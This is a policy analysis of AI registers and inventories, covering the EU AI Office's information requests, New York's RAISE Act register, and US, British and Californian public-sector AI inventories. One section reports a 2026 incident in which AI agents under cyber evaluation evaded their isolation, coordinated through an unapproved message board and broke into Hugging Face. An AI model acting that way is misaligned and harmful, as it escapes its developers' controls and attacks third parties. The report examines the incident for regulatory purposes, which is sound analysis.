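For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before these powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

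The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

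According to Euractiv, the Commission used the requests to ask some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv reports that these companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright, whereas Mondaq describes companies that had done neither.

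Other reports use the figure of 30 for all the requests combined. According to a spokesman cited by the news service MLex (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. It is therefore unclear how many received the safety questions, or how many received both sets.

These numbers suggest that many companies neglect even a duty to publish while nobody can fine them. They don't show that 30 companies had failed to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk, and the Commission's rough criterion for general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for notification. A missing notification is also much harder to spot than a missing summary, because anyone can check whether a company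 has published a summary.

The requests also suggest that the AI Office has a working list of developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports that these developers received additional questions about their extra duties, so officials must have decided which companies they were. They could have used notifications, public information or earlier informal talks with developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. A list of the recipients would therefore omit some developers the Commission knows about.

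Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine them for not answering. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but a later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that the recipients included Chinese companies.

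Requests like these work for companies the AI Office already knows about. To hear about others, the office has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The whistleblower tool resembles the channel the Future of Life Institute proposed for the American rule. The panel of 60 independent scientists, which has held its first meeting, can also alert the Commission to a model it should designate.

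## New York's register of large AI developers

New York State is compiling a register of large AI developers under its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), whereas the EU's notices concern individual models. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. The state opened an online portal on November 10, 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register there by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect.

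### What an entry contains

According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428 of the General Business Law, a developer files a "disclosure statement" with four kinds of information:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- the names and details of three contacts for government inquiries.

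A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or who did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners with 50 percent or more. Few large public companies have such an owner, so many may have nobody to list.

Companies renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. Each entry covers a company and lists no models or training runs, so a developer could train five new models between two filings without having to update its statement.

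DIGIT may be able to fill this gap without a new law. Section 1428 lets the office prescribe the form and requires the statement to contain whatever information the office asks for. The office can also add reporting duties by regulation, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. It is unclear whether the portal's form asks for more than the four items in the law.

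The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The law doesn't specify whether the list should include their owners and addresses.

Large developers also pay the office's running costs in "pro rata shares". Section 1428 does not specify whether shares depend on revenue or the number of companies. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act. If ten companies had to cover all of it, they would pay an average of about $1 million each. Each additional company would reduce what the others pay, so registered companies would have a small reason to tell DIGIT about a rival that had not filed.

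### Who has to register

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must register, wherever it is headquartered, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in New York.

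A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore infer from a new name on the register that a company had begun its first run of this size, but the register would not show its later runs. In the first year, a company with revenue close to $500 million may not know whether it meets the revenue test until its 2026 accounts close, just before the deadline.

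Several groups fall outside the register:

- frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, however much they spend on training;
- companies that only use, host or build products on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains;
- developers of narrow models, such as one that works only with viral DNA;
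- accredited New York colleges and universities, for academic research, and the Empire AI research consortium.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report when they release a model, and they must tell DIGIT about serious incidents. But they don't register, so DIGIT has no list of the companies these requirements apply to.

Companies that modify someone else's model are harder to classify because the Act doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model must count the compute used by the model's original developer. The National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune or substantially modify models to examine their position more closely.

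### The penalty for not filing

A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. If a company has not filed, DIGIT can, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day and collect the fees it owes. The same daily fine applies if a company fails to correct false information. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, about 0.07 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which a company must register. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would be ten times as high.

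The attorney general can seek much larger penalties for other breaches, up to $1 million for a first violation (only 0.2 percent of $500 million) and $3 million for each later one. These breaches include failing to publish or submit required documents, making certain misleading statements, failing to report an incident, and a large developer violating its own safety framework. Wiley's summary lists the disclosure statement among the required documents, so a company that doesn't register might face both kinds of penalty.

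The state has not explained how it will use these powers against companies that don't register. A spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. The fine is probably not the main consideration for a well-known developer. Developers have to disclose little that is secret on the form, and journalists would quickly notice if OpenAI were missing from a public list. A less visible company would have a better chance of avoiding the register.

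### From the June 2025 bill to the final law

New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered some models made by distillation.

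Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The amendment replaced the bill's whole text with one that is modelled largely on California's law and contains section 1428.

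Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the testing rule in the December 2025 version of the act, and the law firm Willkie (2025) gives the original penalties.

| | Bill of June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Above 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Distilled models | Included if their own compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
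| Companies with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Before release | Test for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

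Some of these changes broadened the law. Without the cost test, it will keep covering runs above 10^26 operations even when cheaper chips bring their cost below $100 million. The lower casualty threshold also brings more risks within its scope. But the final law, like the FRONTIER Act, exempts a laboratory from registration if it spends billions on training and sells almost nothing. The June bill would have given such a laboratory the heaviest duties.

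### The argument for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a serious case for applying laws on frontier AI to large developers rather than to particular models.

Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. Thresholds also leave out the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. Officials would have to decide whether to count compute used for synthetic data and failed experiments, and two states might decide differently.

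Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where one failure of procedure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug maker's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. American law therefore regulates many financial institutions as a whole, but regulates drugs one product at a time.

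One sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI. Some companies might divide this spending among subsidiaries, but judges and regulators already have ways of treating linked companies as one. Only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so such a split would be easy to notice. New York addresses the problem by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

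Ball and Ramakrishnan find another objection more worrying. Dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss those developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

New York's law combines the two approaches. A model's compute helps determine which companies are covered, but many of the duties concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of design a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the faults of a compute threshold. New York's revenue test is also further from their proposal than the June bill's spending test was, because revenue may come from selling advertisements or phones, while spending on AI shows roughly how much a company is developing.

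A list of companies doesn't show what they are training, and New York officials already know that companies such as OpenAI exist. This limitation doesn't undermine the case for regulating companies, because that case is about who should have duties, and those duties can include detailed reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest that companies could regularly disclose whether they have found major new capabilities in any system they are training, storing or deploying, which would give officials much more information than an entry in New York's register does.

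A register could make the company responsible for filing and still require an entry for each large training run. Someone would then have to decide where one run ends and the next begins, which is the kind of question Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. But a mistake would matter less than it does under a compute threshold, because it would affect one entry rather than whether the law covered the company.

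### What the other filings add

The RAISE Act requires several other documents, which contain more about models than the register does.

| Document | Who prepares it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at release | The public |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT and agencies it chooses |
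| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | DIGIT and agencies it chooses |

A transparency report gives a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of any work by outside evaluators. As with the FRONTIER Act's reports, researchers could use these to list released models, but developers don't have to include training compute or the date training began. They can also redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security.

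The quarterly summaries are the only regular filings about models that a company uses internally. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, rather than listing the models and what each one does. The Act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it trains and uses entirely in another state, even though the company itself is on the register.

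### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows how much these documents would reveal about a model in internal testing. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

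The RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, the register would have contained the names of three people DIGIT could contact at OpenAI, but nothing about the agents, the model behind them or the evaluation.

OpenAI would not have needed to publish a transparency report for an unreleased model in this evaluation. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. If OpenAI had already released the model, the report would have covered its intended uses, not an experiment inside the company.

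Whether OpenAI would have owed an incident report is debatable. A "critical safety incident" has to fit one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

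The intrusion does not appear to have injured anyone, which rules out the first and third. Under the Act, an unsupervised cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it poses a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion does not seem to have caused harm on that scale.

The fourth description comes closest. Agents that were supposed to be isolated used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, which looks like a way around its controls. OpenAI could have replied that breaking through a barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. The Act also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, although a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test of deception.

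The earlier version of the law would have made a report much more likely. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the "safety incidents" it covered included autonomous behaviour and control failures, and an incident could qualify before anyone was hurt if it provided evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Hochul wanted a more specific law, but in this case the more specific definition might have excused a company from reporting that its agents had attacked another company.

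If the final law had required a report, the 72 hours would have started when OpenAI determined that such an incident had occurred, or knew enough to reasonably believe it had. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due by July 23, ten days after the attack ended and a week after Hugging Face disclosed it. DIGIT would have learned from it that the incident involved internal use, which Hugging Face might not have known. Hugging Face could have filed its own report as a member of the public, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

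The quarterly summary would have come even later. According to the National Law Review, guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. The summary for July to September would have been due on October 30, more than three months after the attack. An earlier summary might have contained a warning if OpenAI had already assessed this risk. But the Act does not define "internal use", so it is uncertain whether an evaluation counts as internal use.

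The case partly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan. The damage came from many agents acting together and from a failure to isolate them, and neither would appear in a record of training compute. But a list of companies would not have revealed the danger either. Officials could have asked useful questions beforehand only if OpenAI had been required to tell them which models it was testing internally, what those models could do and how it contained them.

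### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, so it was in force during the intrusion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws have the same scope, including compute and revenue thresholds. California requires safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. If the intrusion qualified, a report was due by about August 4. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed one.

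California's SB 53 did not create a register of developers, and it gives its state agency no broad power to make rules. New York's law is easier to extend because DIGIT can issue regulations. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires independent compliance audits.

### Registrations by December 2026

It is unclear whether any company had registered by December 2026. DIGIT's duty to publish a list takes effect with the rest of section 1428 on January 1, 2027, so it did not have to name any company before then. Reports that mention OpenAI and Anthropic describe them as required to register, not as having registered.

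New York was still hiring staff as the deadline approached. In September the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law, and more full-time employees were due to join. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it. Both offices should be able to handle a handful of short company entries. Judging the safety frameworks and risk summaries will be harder, and a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT with that work.

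## Governments' lists of the AI systems they use themselves

The US federal government, the British government and the state of California have all tried to list the AI systems they use, and each has struggled to get complete answers from its own departments. This should be easier than listing private companies' models, because a government bought or built its own systems, can order its staff to report them, and doesn't need new powers over anyone else.

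### The federal inventory since 2020

On December 3, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which told federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, share the lists with one another and publish them. The order exempted classified and sensitive uses, along with research. Congress then wrote the disclosure requirement into the defence authorisation act for 2023.

US federal agencies list their AI by "use case". *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. One chatbot can therefore have several entries, and the model behind it has no entry of its own.

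The inventories have lasted much longer than the federal rule on training runs. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but his budget office kept the inventories, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Trump had started them himself, and by then they also had a basis in statute.

Early compliance was poor. In October and November 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford searched for published inventories from up to 220 agencies. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) reports that nearly half had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Some agencies may have sent inventories to OMB without publishing them, which the search would have missed. GAO later found that 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies it reviewed had submitted an inventory for fiscal year 2022.

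Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of staff and expertise, made worse by vague orders. They recommend that such orders specify which agencies must comply, which applications count as AI, and how to interpret an agency's silence.

The published totals come from several sources whose counting methods differ slightly. The 2022 figures below are from GAO, and the 2023 figure is from Brookings. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates the first 2024 release to December 16, 2024, and the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* gives the larger total OMB had reached by January 23, 2025. The latest total is from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

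| Edition | Entries | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241, of which 888 were public | 20 |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, first release | 1,757 | Some large departments missing |
| 2024, updated in January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56, or 41 by Brookings' count |

The drop in 2023 probably does not mean that agencies used less AI. The 2022 lists contained many entries that did not belong there.

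### Wrong and incomplete entries

In December 2023 GAO reported that 15 of the 20 inventories for 2022 had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required facts, such as which office was responsible for a use or whether it was already in operation. Nine listed research projects although the instructions excluded them, and these made up 277 of the 1,241 entries. The State Department listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI. Four agencies entered some uses twice.

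Agencies blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions. The form also caused problems. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as the stage of development for some tools because none of the listed stages fitted and there was no "other" option.

An auditor can find most of these errors by reading the list, but can't find a use that an agency never reported. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration both told GAO that they had no AI uses. That may be true, but an auditor can't confirm it from their empty lists.

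GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the Department of Homeland Security more closely. According to Federal News Network, the department's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity. Officials told GAO that one of the two was not AI. FedScoop's *DHS's initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn't AI* identifies it as Automated Scoring and Feedback, a predictive model for sharing information about cyber threats.

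One mistake in two entries is weak evidence of the error rate in the other 19. The more useful finding was that the department reviewed each use before listing it but did not check whether the use was AI. In October 2024 the department told each of its components to appoint an inventory manager, who must consult people with technical knowledge of a use before adding it. The department listed 198 uses that year, not counting classified tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

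### What later guidance changed

The original instructions, from a council of agencies' chief information officers, required little more than a name, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the public could see the entry. OMB's 2025 guidance is much more detailed. Agencies must include AI that a contractor runs for them and AI embedded in other software. If they are unsure whether to report something, they should include it. When an agency drops a use, it must list that use one more time, marked as retired.

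An agency that uses no AI must now report that to OMB and post a notice on its website. This resolves the problem Stanford raised about agencies that published nothing, because an agency with neither an inventory nor a notice has not complied.

OMB also decided that it was impractical for agencies to report every use of AI in ordinary commercial software. Its guidance lists 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, which an agency may report once however many offices use AI for them. Agencies must still report any "high-impact" use separately. The total of 3,611 therefore leaves out much of the everyday AI in federal offices. That seems sensible, since an official looking for systems that affect people's benefits has little use for thousands of entries about email.

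The definition of uses that agencies must flag became narrower. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. Under the Trump administration's rules, they flag a use as high-impact if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 percent to 12.3 percent.

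Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 32 had lost the designation, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. More than half of the 32 lost it because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight entries gained the designation. Most of the designated uses that Brookings could match kept it, so the new wording changed less than it could have. But agencies can easily use that wording to justify leaving out a tool whose score an employee reads before deciding.

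### More AI or better reporting

The headline increase for 2025 was 105 percent, which compares 3,611 use cases with the total in the first release for 2024. That release lacked several agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and Education, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. The 2024 total grew by 376 over the next five weeks, far too fast for new use of AI to explain. Compared with the updated 2024 total, the increase for 2025 is 69 percent.

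New participants account for little of the rest of the increase. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, but all the small agencies together supplied only 60 entries. Based on Brookings' averages, about 85 percent of the increase came from 13 large agencies, whose average rose from 114 entries to 211.

Some of the growth in reported uses almost certainly reflects greater use of AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI went from 32 uses to 282, accounting for nearly half of the increase. These tools were new, so few agencies could have been using them for years without reporting them. Other kinds of AI rose from 539 uses to 828, and better reporting could explain a larger share of that rise.

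Brookings attributes the growth to both causes but does not say how much each contributed. The inventory has a field for the date a use went into operation or its pilot began, which could help separate the two. A researcher could count the uses in the 2025 edition that began before 2024 but were missing from earlier lists. Matching entries from year to year is difficult, however, because some agencies give their uses no permanent number and some uses change names.

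The total is also a poor measure of how much AI is in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half.

### Britain's missing records

The British government chose a narrower list with fuller entries. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, is a template in which a public body describes a tool, its purpose, its data and the role of staff in the decision. It is meant for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

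The government made the standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had added a record since the requirement began. More records appeared in December, and by January 2025 there were 33. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, cited that number in its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*. The committee criticised the slow progress on transparency and warned that it put public trust at risk.

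The British and American totals are not comparable, because the British standard leaves out most internal tools. But even for a narrower list, 33 records from the whole of government is very few. The requirement alone produced almost no records in its first nine months, and most came after the press reported that they were missing.

### California's inventory with no entries

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. The term covers systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

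For the first edition of its list, the California Department of Technology emailed instructions to 204 agencies and printed the legal definition of a high-risk system on the form. It sent weekly reminders, and 198 agencies replied. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that none of the 198 used a high-risk system.

The 97 percent response rate measures only the share of agencies that returned the form. Each agency applied the definition to its own systems, and the report describes no check of the answers. The corrections and employment departments both replied.

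CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, pointed out that the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend. According to the state legislature's analysts, the employment department had also used a fraud detection system that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

The next edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), was published in June and lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial.

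| System in use | Agency | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner is referred to |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Priority for education; the top score bars a prisoner from two re-entry programmes |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Response to parole violations; recommendations on ending parole |
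| Proctorio | California State University | Students' academic records and finances |
| Turnitin AI Writing Detection Tool | California State University | Students' academic records and finances |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Access to unemployment benefits |

The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so the earlier answer was wrong by the department's own later judgement. The law covers systems that assist a decision as well as those that replace one, so COMPAS is not exempt just because staff can override it and must never rely on its score alone.

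The technology department said it found more systems because it reviewed the replies in more detail and asked follow-up questions, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*. That can't fully explain the increase, because the department interviewed only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. The interviews could confirm or remove an entry, but they could not uncover a system at an agency that had reported none. Ten agencies reported a system before any interviews, up from none a year earlier. Clearer instructions and embarrassment over the first result may have contributed.

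Six of the ten agencies then withdrew their entries after deciding that their systems did not meet the definition. Some of these withdrawals may well be right, but California left the final decision to each agency. One of the technology department's questions was whether a system's output led to an immediate decision or fed into a more comprehensive review. An agency could use the second answer to argue that almost any tool with a human reviewer falls outside the list, although the law's wording gives little support for that argument.

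The law also exempts the courts and the University of California. LAist reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos. CalMatters is compiling its own inventory of automated systems in state and local government, which outsiders could compare with the official one.

### How an agency loses track of its AI

Even officials who want to report honestly have to decide what counts as AI. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as AI uses, sometimes more than once, while others left them out. Before the federal inventory existed, a survey of AI in federal agencies needed a large team to judge whether each tool met a definition of machine learning, and a New York City task force on automated decisions split largely because its members could not agree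 on what counted as an automated decision.

A supplier can also add an AI feature to software an agency already uses through a routine update, with no new contract or budget request to alert the people who compile the inventory. OMB's guidance covers such features, but someone at the agency has to notice them first. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed federal uses for which Brookings could identify the developer. Since suppliers know much more about new AI features than their customers do, an agency could require suppliers to announce them as a term of their contracts.

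Staff may also use systems that their employer doesn't own. In June 2021 GAO reported on 20 federal agencies with law enforcement officers that owned or used facial recognition. Most did not track which outside systems, such as those owned by state and local bodies, their employees used. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start doing so, and ten had by November 2023. An inventory based on purchases would miss both this use and an employee pasting a document into a free chatbot.

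Two offices that know about the same tool may still classify it differently. PATTERN, a Justice Department tool, predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who can leave prison early. One office in the department listed what appears to be this tool as high-impact, and another as not high-impact. Within Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency decided that a use was not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. But the border agency kept the high-impact label for uses whose output was not the "sole basis" for action.

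Differing interpretations probably explain much of this, but agencies also have a reason to prefer the lower classification. For each deployed high-impact use, an agency must answer nine more questions about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals, and follow minimum rules for managing the risks. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about these safeguards. Private providers that file in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems also classify their own products.

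The rules permit other omissions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Agencies can also withhold an entry from the public where the law allows it, though OMB forbids them to do so merely to avoid embarrassment. Secrecy would be less of a concern if agencies kept complete classified lists, but in March 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department had no high-level plan for a comprehensive inventory of its AI. The department had not fully carried out GAO's recommendations by November 2023.

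Finally, an agency that files a poor list faces few consequences. OMB's guidance sets deadlines but no penalty for missing them. California's technology department planned "Executive level outreach" to the six agencies that had not replied, including the secretary of state's office. Fines would only move public money from one office to another. A budget office could instead refuse to fund any AI system that an agency has not listed, much as Hadfield and her co-authors would bar companies from deploying unregistered models. This rule would work well for new purchases but much less well for free tools and software updates.

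### Laptops at the National Archives

An agency that can't keep track of its equipment is unlikely to keep better track of the AI features in its software. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) tracks its laptops, phones, servers and other IT equipment in a database. In an evaluation dated February 25, 2026, its inspector general found the database incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable.

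The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined the full database of more than 25,000 records. Over 2,500 had no asset tag, the unique number that connects a record to a physical device. More than 19,000, or 78 percent, didn't name a person responsible. Some of these devices may be servers or spare laptops that no single person uses, so a missing name doesn't mean the device was lost. But the database also listed equipment under people who had left the agency, and included "virtual machines", which exist only as software and should not have been there.

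Much of the trouble began in 2022, when a support contractor left without handing over complete and accurate data. NARA loaded what it received into its own system without promptly checking it. It later counted equipment by hand and surveyed its staff, but the gaps remained.

The agency's routine practices made the problem worse. It was supposed to compare its records each month with the list of departing employees, but it did not do so between January and April 2025, and its written procedures did not mention the task. When the IT office issued a laptop, it was supposed to transfer responsibility to an officer in the employee's own unit, but it kept the laptops under its own codes because that was simpler. As a result, the officers best placed to notice a missing device had no record that they were responsible for it. Those officers usually do this work on top of their main jobs, and the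 agency had not given them the required annual training.

The evaluation did not cover AI, and problems at one agency don't prove that others are as bad. But AI features may be harder to track than laptops, because a feature can arrive in an update that nobody reads about, while a laptop can be found and labeled. The inspector general made ten recommendations, including a full reconciliation of the records. NARA has also acquired its own copy of the tracking software, so its contractors no longer need to bring theirs.

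## The EU's public database of high-risk AI systems

The American, British and Californian lists of public-sector AI rely on agencies to describe products they often bought from someone else. The EU's AI Act gives part of this work to the suppliers, who will have to enter certain systems in an EU-wide database. Public bodies will have to add their own uses, and most of the database will be public. The rules that determine which systems belong there were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

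A product's entry describes an AI system with a particular purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. The model inside the system has no entry of its own, but the developer of a very large model must notify the Commission separately.

### Who files

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless its supplier can claim an exemption.

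Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A welfare office that builds its own software is therefore a provider as well as a user. Article 49, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to register itself and its high-risk system before selling the system or putting it into service. A public body must register its own use before that use begins.

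Private users don't have to register. A loan applicant could look up a credit-scoring product in the database but couldn't find out which banks use it. On the home page of its *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the European Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but the database can't provide that under these rules.

A public body's entry must link to the provider's entry, so a provider that fails to register also delays its public customers. Under Article 26, a public body that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the provider. McKernon and colleagues wanted business customers to make similar checks for frontier models.

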